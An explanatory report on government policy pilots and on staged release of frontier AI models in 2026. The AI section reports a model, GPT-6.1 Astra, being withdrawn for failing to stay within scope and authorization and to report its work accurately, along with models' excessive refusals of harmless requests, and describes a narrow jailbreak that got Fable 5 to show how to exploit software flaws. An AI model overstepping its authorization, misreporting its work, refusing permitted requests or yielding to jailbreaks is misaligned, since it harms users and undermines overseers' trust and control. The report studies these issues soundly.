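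Job schemes can have a similar problem if the people they help take jobs that others would have filled, as in the French coaching trial described earlier. Price changes can also help a reform, as cheaper equipment might have done for telehealth.

### Results that were too good from the start

An effect can also appear to shrink at scale even when the reform has not changed. If governments expand only the pilots with the best results, they will tend to pick ones whose results were inflated by luck, and later results will be closer to the true effect.

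Suppose many pilots test reforms that each raise employment by 2 percentage points, and each pilot's estimate has a standard error of 2 points. An estimate must be above about 3.9 points to be statistically significant. Only about one pilot in six will reach that threshold, and the average estimate among those will be about 5 points. If the government expands those reforms and measures their effects accurately, the average will fall to 2 points. The effect will seem to have dropped by 60 per cent even though the sites, staff and market were the same. This selection effect probably accounts for part of the 74 per cent fall in China, where the central government had reason to choose policies with impressive trials. Larger pilots reduce the problem because their estimates vary less.

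The same thing can happen when journals choose which trials to publish. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied nudges, small changes to how a choice or reminder is presented, such as a simpler letter about a benefit. They compared trials published in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The average effect in the journals was several times larger. Wang and Yang cite this research as an example of effects shrinking at scale. But DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and much of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. If they are right, the effects seemed to shrink mainly because the published trials had overstated how well nudges usually work.

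### Remedies and their costs

Choosing pilot sites at random would remove site bias on average. Allcott illustrated this by treating his 111 energy trials as the whole country and checking how well smaller samples of them predicted the overall average. Randomly chosen sites predicted it better than the same number of sites taken in the order in which utilities had joined. Adjusting the early results for known differences between utilities was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and did worse than random choice even with more.

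Getting the chosen sites to take part is difficult. Researchers evaluating an American job training programme under a 1982 law approached 200 training sites, and only 16 agreed to host a trial. A central government can order its own offices to join, but reluctant managers may run the pilot badly. Random choice is also less useful with very few sites, since three areas drawn by lot could all be rich.

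A government with good background data can instead choose sites that resemble the places where it might later introduce the reform. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* takes this approach. The k-median problem is to place a fixed number of points as close as possible to all the others. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) compares ways of choosing sites by how good the resulting policy decisions are. In its simulations, random sites did poorly when policymakers took the results at face value, in some cases hardly better than sites chosen because they looked most promising. Policymakers made better decisions when they knew how the sites had been chosen and corrected for it. These methods depend on knowing in advance which characteristics matter, and in the energy trials much of the variation came from factors nobody had measured.

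To test whether its ordinary offices can deliver the reform, the government can have them run the pilot with the staff and budget they would have nationally, and record any extra money that local managers add. A bad result is then harder to interpret, because the offices may have failed to deliver a good policy. The Kenyan design avoids this problem by testing both providers, but it needs more schools to measure each effect with the same precision. A short process pilot beforehand can also give ordinary staff time to learn the job.

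Evaluators can detect shortages and price changes only by applying the reform to whole markets and comparing them with markets that don't have it. These trials are large and expensive, and even the French coaching study could not measure the total effect on employment precisely. They can also miss national shortages. If California had reduced class sizes in only ten districts, those districts could have recruited good teachers from the rest of the state, and the trial would have looked better than the full reform. Evaluators can record where the new teachers came from and estimate how many would be available nationally, but they would then be forecasting the effect rather than measuring it.

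If none of these remedies is practical, ministers can still work out how far the benefits could fall before the reform stopped being worthwhile. Suppose a pilot produces benefits worth £150 for every £100 it costs. If costs stay the same, the national scheme can lose a third of those benefits and still break even. A fall of about a quarter, like the one between Opower's early and later sites, would leave roughly £112, so there would still be a case for going ahead. A fall of 74 per cent would leave £39. A reform with such a narrow margin needs a second, more realistic trial before national rollout. One that returned £500 for every £100 in its pilot would still be worthwhile after either fall.

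## Do pilot results decide what happens to a contested reform?

A government can wait for a sound pilot to finish and then ignore the result. The best count of how often governments act on trials is in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024), which followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the consultancy BIT. In each trial, a city department sent people a letter, postcard, email or text message, for example to ask them to pay an overdue bill or encourage them to apply to join the police. The trial tested whether a reworded or additional message worked better than what the city had done before.

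Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking the departments what they had sent since the tests. Cities had adopted the tested message in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 per cent. Whether the message had worked made little difference, as cities adopted 30 per cent of the messages that had produced a statistically significant benefit and 25 per cent of the rest. So about half of the 20 adopted messages had not shown a significant benefit.

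Adoption depended much more on whether the city had already been sending a similar message. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where a trial reworded an existing message, but kept the message in only 6 of the 52 cases where the trial introduced a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of nudge units, to predict this gap. Their average prediction was 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55.

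The likely explanation is that somebody already had the job of sending the old letter and only had to change the words, whereas a new letter needed a new routine. Postage was probably not the obstacle, because the gap was about the same for emails and texts. City employees who had not adopted a successful message said it would help most if their leaders made it a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes.

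The evidence may have mattered more than these figures suggest. Cities adopted 17 per cent of the messages in the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38 per cent in the third with the largest. Each third had only about 24 trials, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to more than 40 percentage points. When a city adopted one of several versions it had tested, it chose the most effective one in five cases out of six. Some cities also reused an idea elsewhere, and they reported doing this more often after a significant result.

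These were also easy changes to make. Lawyers and political staff had approved the messages before the trials began, and no mayor's reputation depended on the wording of a reminder. A contested reform has the attention from leaders that these messages lacked, but it also has opponents. Adoption figures from elsewhere don't show whether attention or opposition matters more. DellaVigna and colleagues cite research on 41 innovations funded by the American aid agency USAID, of which 24 per cent reached over a million people. Among the finished Chinese experiments described earlier, 54 per cent went national.

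### Disagreements that a result can settle

A pilot has the best chance of changing minds when people want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. Hirsch (2016), in *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations*, models a leader and a subordinate who share a goal but believe in different policies. The subordinate has less reason to work hard on a policy he thinks is wrong. Hirsch shows that observing a policy's outcome, or deliberately experimenting, can ease this problem, and that the leader often motivates the subordinate by trying the policy the subordinate prefers.

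This also makes the result more informative. If a sceptical manager runs a pilot half-heartedly and it fails, nobody can tell whether the policy or the manager was at fault. If he runs his preferred policy with full effort and it still fails, he has a better reason to change his mind.

People who share a goal and reason correctly may still disagree after a pilot. In the earlier example, the pilot gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and the reform was worth introducing if it had more than about a 44 per cent chance of being good. If a supporter starts by putting that chance at 80 per cent and an opponent puts it at 40 per cent, a favourable result should raise the opponent's estimate to 73 per cent, and both would then want the reform. An unfavourable result should lower the supporter's estimate only to 50 per cent, so the supporter would still want it. A second, independent unfavourable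 result would lower that estimate to 20 per cent, and both would then oppose the reform.

Hirsch's model assumes a shared goal, which people lack when they disagree about a reform's aims or who should bear its burdens. A trial may even sharpen such a dispute by showing some people that they would lose out.

### Five contested reforms

The table compares five reforms that governments tried out while people disagreed about them.

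| Trial | Who set the test | Finding | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm congestion charge, 2006 | A national government that needed the Green Party's support | Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth | Permanent charge from August 2007 | City residents voted for it |
| Ontario basic income, 2017–19 | The province's Liberal government | No result, because the trial ended early | Cancellation | A new government objected to the cost |
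| Voter identification in England, 2018–19 | Ministers already committed to the policy | Polling staff turned away a small share of voters; no measurable effect on fraud | National law in 2022 | A manifesto promise |
| Arkansas Medicaid work requirement, 2018–19 | The state, with federal permission | About 18,000 people lost coverage; no measured rise in employment | A judge stopped it, but Congress passed a national version in 2025 | Budget savings and a belief that claimants should work |
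| Short-selling rules, 2005–07 | The US financial regulator | Removing a restriction did little harm | Repeal in 2007 | The evidence supported a change the regulator was already considering |

### Stockholm

The Stockholm trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid up to 20 kronor each time they crossed a boundary around the inner city on a weekday. Before the 2002 election, the city's leading party had promised not to introduce a charge, but the Greens made a trial a condition of supporting the national government. Most residents opposed the charge before it began.

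The trial had no randomly chosen comparison group, but its timing provided fairly good evidence that the charge reduced traffic. Extra buses started running in August 2005, and car traffic hardly changed until the charge began in January. Traffic then dropped immediately, and much of it returned when the charge stopped. An economic trend would be unlikely to change direction on both dates.

In September 2006 about 53 per cent of the city's voters supported the charge, excluding blank ballots. Fourteen neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and a clear majority there opposed it. The centre-right parties that won the general election that day brought the charge back, but used the revenue for roads. The trial had shown how the charge affected traffic, but politicians could not use traffic counts to decide whether commuters from outside the city should have a say or who should benefit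 from the money.

### Ontario

Ontario's pilot enrolled about 4,000 people on low incomes and a smaller comparison group. A single person could receive up to C$16,989 a year, minus half of anything they earned. The payments were to last three years so researchers could follow participants' work, health and housing.

The province finished enrolling people in spring 2018, shortly before an election. The Progressive Conservatives said during the campaign that they would let the pilot continue, but after winning in June, they cancelled it at the end of July. The minister responsible called it expensive and unsustainable. Payments stopped in March 2019, after a court refused to overturn the decision.

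Researchers later surveyed some former recipients, many of whom reported better health. But these people had volunteered to answer and the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot replace the planned evaluation. The cancellation provides no evidence about whether a basic income works, but it shows that a pilot needs political protection for as long as it runs.

A government that would not introduce a basic income whatever the results had some reason to stop paying for the test. But participants had made plans based on three years of payments, and most of the scientific value would have come from the years the new government cancelled.

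### Voter identification in England

Five English councils required voters to show identification at the local elections in May 2018, and ten did so in May 2019. Some areas accepted the polling card sent to each voter, while others required photographic identification or allowed a choice of documents. The Conservatives had promised voter identification in their 2017 manifesto, so this was another case where a minister's commitment came before the evidence.

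Supporters wanted to prevent people from voting in someone else's name. The police recorded 28 allegations of this offence across the United Kingdom in 2017. If these had been spread evenly over nearly 400 council areas, five pilot areas would have had fewer than one in total. No pilot of this size could have measured a reduction in the offence, although some cases may go unnoticed.

The pilot results included only some of the people the rule excluded. According to the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, about 350 people in 2018 and about 750 in 2019 went away to find identification and did not return. These figures leave out anyone who stayed at home because they knew they had no suitable identification. The commission also warned that the pilots could not show how the rule would work everywhere at a general election, when many more people vote.

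The Elections Act 2022 made photographic identification compulsory, and English voters first needed it in May 2023. The commission estimated that the rule prevented about 14,000 people from voting, or 0.25 per cent of those who tried to vote at a polling station. Supporters may consider this acceptable for the sake of public confidence in elections, while opponents may think it absurd as a response to 28 allegations. The pilots helped officials with practical matters such as staff training, but they could not have settled that disagreement.

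### Arkansas and the national work requirement

The federal government and the states jointly fund Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Federal officials can let a state depart from the usual rules for a "demonstration", which the state must evaluate. Under one such demonstration, Arkansas began requiring some adults in June 2018 to report 80 hours a month of work, training or volunteering. Anyone who failed to do so for three months could lose their insurance for the rest of the year.

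About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement in March 2019. Harvard researchers surveyed people in Arkansas and in neighbouring states without the requirement, and found no increase in employment. Among people in the affected age group who lost coverage, 64 per cent put off taking medicine because of the cost, according to a summary of the research in *Nebraska Ran the Medicaid Work Rule Test* (2026), from the opinion newsletter Latina Lista. Money Talks News' *Medicaid Work Requirements Go National* reports that many participants did not know about the requirement or found it too burdensome to prove that they met it.

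A survey over a few months could have missed a small rise in employment, and the judge stopped the scheme before anyone could test its long-term effects. But most of the people affected already worked or qualified for an exemption, which left little room for a large increase. The judge found that federal officials had not properly considered whether the scheme would help provide health coverage, which is Medicaid's legal purpose. He did not rule on whether the scheme had worked.

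In July 2025 President Trump signed a law extending work requirements to most of the country. *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 44 states, including Washington, DC, that must apply them from 1 January 2027. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, projects that about 5.3 million people will lose coverage by 2034 because of the requirements. Opponents see this loss of coverage as the main harm, but it also accounts for much of the money the law is expected to save. Some supporters want those savings. Others believe that adults who can work should do so in return for public insurance, whether or not a rule raises employment, so the Arkansas results give them little reason to change their minds.

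Supporters who expected the rule to get people into work have a reason to reconsider. They could reply that Arkansas ran the scheme badly, relying heavily on online reporting at first. With better administration, they could say, fewer people would lose coverage by mistake. Nebraska began enforcing the new federal rules in May 2026, so it offers an early test of this reply.

In the first four months of its Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska denied coverage to 14 per cent of 4,089 new applicants and ended it for 7 per cent of 7,280 people renewing, about 1,080 people in total, according to TechTarget's *Neb. Medicaid work requirements yield 7% coverage losses*. State officials emphasise that 93 per cent of existing enrollees kept their insurance. Most of the denials followed a failure to answer a request for information, so they don't show that people refused to work. Nebraska can also accept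 people's own declarations when its databases don't settle whether they qualify, but states must demand formal proof from January 2028, so losses may rise.

On 13 November 2026 the federal government let states wait until 30 June 2027 to deny or end coverage under Medicaid work requirements. Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, reports that states can use the time to test and improve their systems. The delay resembles a process pilot, since states cannot reject the policy. Democrats, who won the House of Representatives that month, want to repeal the requirements, but the president could veto a repeal.

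### A regulator that followed its own test

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. From 1938 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, restricted short sales when a share's price was falling. Supporters of this "uptick rule" thought it stopped speculators from driving prices down, while critics thought it hindered trading for no benefit.

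In May 2005 the SEC suspended the restriction on short selling for about a third of the 3,000 largest American companies' shares. It ranked shares by trading volume within each market and took every third one. This method was not strictly random, but it is hard to see how it could have favoured one side. Economists could then compare nearly 1,000 pilot shares with the rest under the same market conditions. Short selling increased somewhat in the pilot shares, but suspending the restriction did little to make prices more volatile. The SEC cited this evidence when it repealed the restriction in mid-2007.

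The SEC had several advantages over the governments in the other cases. It controlled both the test and the rule, it could measure trades every day, and most people on both sides wanted orderly markets. But it had been considering looser rules for years, so the pilot may have made repeal easier to defend without being the main reason for it.

The pilot also took place in fairly calm markets, so it provided little evidence about a crash. Share prices then collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008. In February 2010, after pressure from companies and politicians, the commissioners voted three to two for a new restriction. It applies only when a share has fallen by at least 10 per cent in a day, so someone who accepted every result of the pilot could still support it.

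### A stage gate written into law

A legislature can limit what politicians may do without a good trial result, which reduces the risk that they ignore the trial. The US Congress did this in 2010 when it created the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation. The centre tests new ways to deliver and pay for care under Medicaid and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. For example, it might give a group of doctors a share of any money they save.

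The health secretary may expand one of these pilots, which the centre calls models, only if the expansion is likely to reduce spending without lowering the quality of care, or to improve quality without raising spending. The expansion must not limit anyone's benefits, and the chief actuary of the agency that runs both insurance programmes must certify that it would not increase spending.

The centre had tested 70 models by January 2025, and only four had passed, according to *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The actuary's officials told GAO that they certify a model if they think it is 90 to 95 per cent likely to save money.

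This is a demanding standard. Suppose the best estimate is that a model would save $50 million a year, with a standard error of $50 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of any saving is about 84 per cent, so the model fails, even though expanding it would save money on average. With the same standard error, the estimate would have to reach about $64 million to pass at 90 per cent. The standard protects taxpayers from expensive mistakes but rejects some models that would have saved money.

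CBO (2023) examined evaluations of 49 models that began between 2011 and 2020, and found statistically significant savings in six. The centre spent $7.9 billion running its models over the decade, and they reduced spending on care by $2.6 billion, for a net cost of $5.4 billion after rounding. CBO had originally expected the centre to save money, and its old method would have predicted a saving of $2.8 billion over the same years.

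The net cost does not show that the gate failed, because CBO's total leaves out any losses the gate prevented. CBO estimates that the certified models saved a net $2.6 billion, while the others cost $8 billion. Without a gate, the government might have expanded some of those others nationwide. Testing was expensive, however, and found few successes. CBO projects a further net cost of $1.3 billion for 2021 to 2030, though it expects annual savings to exceed annual costs during that decade as successful models accumulate.

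Officials have also approved a model whose early savings were not confirmed after expansion. The Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program coached people at high risk of diabetes on diet and exercise. The tested version saved $2,650 per person in its first 15 months, and officials certified it for expansion in 2016. By 2021 the expanded version had reached only 4,848 people, and evaluators had found no evidence that it saved Medicare money.

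Many of the trials are weak because doctors and hospitals can choose whether to take part. They tend to join when they expect to gain and leave when they face losses, and a strict rule at the end of a trial cannot correct for who chose to enter it. Among 18 finished models with final evaluations, the share of healthcare organisations that dropped out ranged from zero to 78 per cent. Only two of the 24 models running in January 2025 were compulsory, though the centre plans more.

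Officials also have some freedom to work around the certification requirement. They can add a promising part of a model to Medicare through ordinary regulation, as they did in 2023 with advance payments to small and rural groups of doctors. The model those payments came from had produced significant savings but had no certificate. Officials can also redesign an unsuccessful idea and test it again. Nine of the 24 current models were successors to earlier ones. Retesting may be a sensible way to learn, but each new attempt gives an idea another chance to pass by luck.

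Congress could write this gate because it had agreed in advance which results mattered. The centre has concentrated on spending and has never expanded a model mainly for improving quality. A similar law for voter identification would have needed to state how many lawful voters the country was prepared to turn away to prevent one false vote. Politicians who disagree about a reform are likely to disagree about that number too, and the same could happen with gates for AI systems. If they can't agree on a number, they may set a vague test that a determined minister can always claim to have met.

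### Do trials make unpopular reforms familiar?

Opponents sometimes suspect that a trial is meant to get people used to a reform they would have rejected beforehand. Stockholm's congestion charge seems to fit this suspicion, since a party imposed it on an unwilling public after promising not to, and opinion then shifted.

Trials can bring political benefits whether or not the reform works. *Judging success in policy pilots* (2022), from ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, describes research on the Vanguard programme, which tested new ways of joining up services in England's National Health Service from 2015. The researchers separated the pilots' effects from their political uses and found that the programme had also served other objectives. Later health service documents called it a success. Under such a framework, silencing opposition can count as a political success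 even if patients gain nothing.

A reform's sponsors can also run the trial in a convenient season or pay for improvements that make it more pleasant, such as Stockholm's extra buses. As with the trade reforms described earlier, people who have moved house or changed jobs to suit a reform may vote to keep it for that reason alone.

However, people also learn things during a trial that they could not have learned from an official report. A driver finds out whether she can take the bus, how much the charge costs her each month, and whether she gets home sooner, which she could not have worked out from an average for the city. The legal scholar Colleen Chien, in The Regulatory Review's *How Federal Agencies Have Used Rigorous Policy Pilots to Learn*, quotes an American appeals court that thought "a month of experience will be worth a year of hearings" in some situations. The judges were writing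 about regulators, but voters also have to predict how a policy will affect them. In 2005, for example, about 74 per cent of those voting in Edinburgh rejected a congestion charge they had never tried. A trial might not have changed the result, but voters would have known more about the charge.

A shift in opinion alone doesn't show whether people have learned something or just become used to the reform. Surveys could help distinguish the two by asking people before and after the pilot what they expect the reform to do. If those who come to support it have also corrected a mistaken belief about traffic or cost, they have probably learned something. If their beliefs are the same and only their irritation has faded, there is a stronger case for the objection that they have just become used to it, though people could reply that a policy that no longer bothers them is less of a burden.

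The order of events matters too. Stockholm's charge stopped seven weeks before the referendum, so residents had lived with and without it when they voted, and had to actively choose to bring it back. In Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, a charge began in January 2013 with no end date. Residents had more than a year and a half to get used to it before they voted in September 2014, and 57 per cent opposed it. Politicians kept it anyway because they had already promised the revenue to a package of transport projects, including a new rail tunnel.

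## How are powerful AI systems released in stages today?

Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, often give a new model a *staged release*. They start with few users or few functions and add more later. They usually decide for themselves when to expand the release, and they earn money from expanding it.

### From staff to the public

A model can go through six steps, though many models skip some of them or stop partway.

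| Step | Who gains access | What the developer can observe | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Some or all of its own staff | Almost everything, if it keeps good logs | Yes, at once |
| Outside testers | Government institutes, specialist firms, invited researchers | The weaknesses they report | Yes, at once |
| Selected customers | A few vetted organisations | Real work, as far as contracts allow monitoring | Yes, with some disruption |
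| Paying users | Subscribers and businesses | Much more varied use, mostly through automatic checks | Yes, but more people depend on it |
| General access | Anyone, including free users | The same, on the largest scale | Yes, with the most disruption |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Only what other people report | No |

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. During the first five steps, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents. People send requests to the model through an app or an *API*, a connection that lets other companies' software use it. The developer can monitor those requests and turn access off. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, strip out the safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies.

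How much the developer learns at the earlier steps depends on what it records. Its staff cannot read millions of conversations, so it relies on *classifiers*, small automated systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. It may also need to search past use for signs of an attack. When the American developer Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this policy hurts it with customers but lets it study attempts to get round its safeguards.

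The same statement shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. The US government's order to suspend access for foreign nationals reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on 12 June, three days after the launch, and the company announced that day that it was cutting off every user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models kept running, so customers could use those instead, which made the withdrawal less disruptive. After a model is turned off, however, the code it has written still exists, and people still know about any software flaws it has revealed.

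### GPT-2, and what the term means now

In 2019, OpenAI used the term "staged release" for its release of GPT-2, a model that writes text. It published the weights of four versions, from smallest to largest. The forum post *Staged release* quotes OpenAI's report on the dates. The version with 124 million weights came out in February, followed by one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

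In May, six months before it published the largest model, OpenAI also published samples of text from all four versions. Researchers could use them to look for biases and to train people and software to recognise machine-written text. This was a sensible way to learn about the full model early, because samples are much less risky to publish than weights. But OpenAI could not take back a version it had published, so at each stage it could only choose whether to publish the next one. Researchers may also learn little from a small model about what a larger one can do.

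Developers now keep the weights of many of their most capable models private, and the meaning of "staged release" has shifted. According to the forum post, a staged release today might mean offering a weaker version first, starting with a small number of users, or initially leaving out functions such as *fine-tuning*, which lets customers train the model further for their own purposes. The post's complaint is that the term no longer has a precise definition.

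The post also expresses doubt that stages add much if a developer does everything else well, including testing thoroughly for dangerous abilities, leaving a margin for error and monitoring use. It argued that no company yet did all of this very well, but that most new models were only slightly better than existing ones, so there was little need to introduce them gradually. Stages would matter more, it argued, once a small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible. The post predates the models of 2026, by which time some developers had judged that their models' ability to find and exploit software flaws called for limits on access.

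### Releases in 2026

The table covers prominent releases from April to November 2026.

| Model | First limited access | Wider access | Evidence published in between | Changes and stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April: selected agencies, banks and software firms | No general release; Fable 5 followed in June | Safety report at the first step | Anthropic withheld it from the public and worked on safeguards |
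| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June: Mythos 5, to trusted partners | 9 June: Fable 5, to the public | None, because both came out together | A government order suspended both on 12 June; Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safeguard |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September: selected organisations | Paying users, planned for the following days | "Critical" cyber rating, two days before the launch | The public version refuses advanced cyber requests |
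| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | None announced | October, until OpenAI cancelled it | A short explanation of the fault | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September: vetted cybersecurity partners | 13 October: paying users and developers | Safety report with the wider release | A less restricted version stays with vetted partners |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | 5 November: a few vetted security customers | All approved security customers, planned for the following weeks | Counts of software flaws found, at the first step | None announced at launch |
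| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November: Mythos 5.2, to verified organisations | 9 November: Fable 5.2, to the public | None, because both came out together | Longer testing beforehand; fewer needless refusals |

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of a large increase in capabilities, according to the model's system card, which reports the developer's safety tests. In an announcement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company said that before it could offer such models widely, it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less risky model. This condition resembles a stage gate, except that Anthropic did not say how good the safeguards had to be and would judge them itself. A public version followed in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic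 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

That public version, Fable 5, was a newer model of the same class. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. The selected customers had therefore spent the spring using a predecessor, and they got the new model on the same day as the public.

Willison, who was not one of the selected customers, thought the limited release of Mythos Preview was reasonable because it gave trusted teams extra time to prepare. Defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers get something similar. This is a reason for a limited release even if the developer learns nothing about its model from it. OpenAI made a similar argument for GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in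 Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as highly severe. Mozilla has begun to release fixes.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. Researchers at Amazon did find a narrower one, which got the model to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. The government issued its order after learning of their report. According to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

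Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws and reported that many weaker models could identify them and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the Amazon report showed that a safeguard had failed, but not that the failure gave attackers anything new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. It also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

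The dispute was about what counts as failure. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly all new releases would stop. A government could reply that a narrow jailbreak may be the first sign of a broader one, and that a short suspension does much less harm than a serious attack. But the government did not detail its concern in its letter, and neither side had a published standard to cite. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

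Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably safe, so that a mild jailbreak will usually unlock only something harmless. Refusing more of these requests provides more protection but annoys more users.

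The government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July. Bove points out that this order copied Anthropic's earlier one, in which selected organisations got access before the public. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In late June, OpenAI first released the model to a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). A limited first stage can therefore reflect political pressure as well as a developer's own caution.

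After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would take and how easily someone could obtain the technique. The Amazon finding might have scored low, at least on the first measure. The scale could make future arguments about a recall more orderly, though it would also apply to the companies drafting it.

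### Tests that could fail, or delivery schedules?

A stage works as a test only if a bad result would lead the developer to delay, change or cancel the next one. The best example is OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Businesses would probably have noticed these faults only after giving the model real tasks, so stopping the release spared customers some harm. OpenAI gave up an October launch while competing fiercely with Anthropic, so the decision is hard to dismiss as publicity.

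The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached paying users and developers on 17 November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *Research*, the company's list of releases, shows that it launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October in the meantime. OpenAI advertised Sol as nearly as capable as Astra for programming and office work, at a fifth of the price. Sol may not have had Astra's fault, but a gate that applies only to the top model protects less if a nearly equal one can go on sale the same week.

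The release of Gemini 4 Argon looks more like a delivery schedule. On 30 September Google gave the model to approved teams in Fairwind, its programme for vetted cybersecurity partners. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google said paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would be next, but did not say when. Thirteen days later Google opened the model to those groups and to subscribers on a cheaper plan. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that free users still had to wait.

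Google used the interval to test the model's safeguards further, as Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon* reports, and it kept a less restricted version for vetted specialists. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* says the model's safety assessments covered biological misuse, cyber threats and unauthorised actions by autonomous agents. Google had set no date for the public release, so it could have waited longer without breaking a promise. But it had not said what result would make it wait, and it went ahead with the release in the order it had announced.

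OpenAI's two other models in the table had similar plans. In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a level above "High" on its own risk scale. OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra where stricter controls were not met. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the rollout two days later. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI told paying users to expect the model "over the coming days". It also announced the expansion of GPT-6 Cyber to all approved customers on the day the first few got it. In both cases, OpenAI had decided on the next stage before the first customers could report anything, although it could still have changed its mind.

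The August warning did affect the general version of GPT-6 Astra, which refuses advanced cyber requests. More broadly, developers have used early stages mainly to decide which functions to offer and how strict to make the safeguards, much as a process pilot tests how to deliver a policy. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic changed its biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55 per cent fewer unneeded blocks than its predecessor.

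Anthropic tested the 5.2 models for longer than earlier ones and used new kinds of evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The US government and outside evaluators also reviewed the models before the launch. Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, presented the longer tests as the company's answer to Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down, and added that "pacing is not like pausing". The tests could have delayed the release, but Anthropic's *Announcements* dates it to 9 November, the day before the company began presenting its shares to investors. Anthropic therefore had a reason to release on time, much as ministers facing an election have a reason to want a pilot finished on time.

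The developers' written policies leave them a lot of room to continue developing and releasing models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a release. The study assessed only the written policies, not the companies' conduct, and it does not cover revisions made in 2026. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company may stop even when its policy allows it to go ahead.

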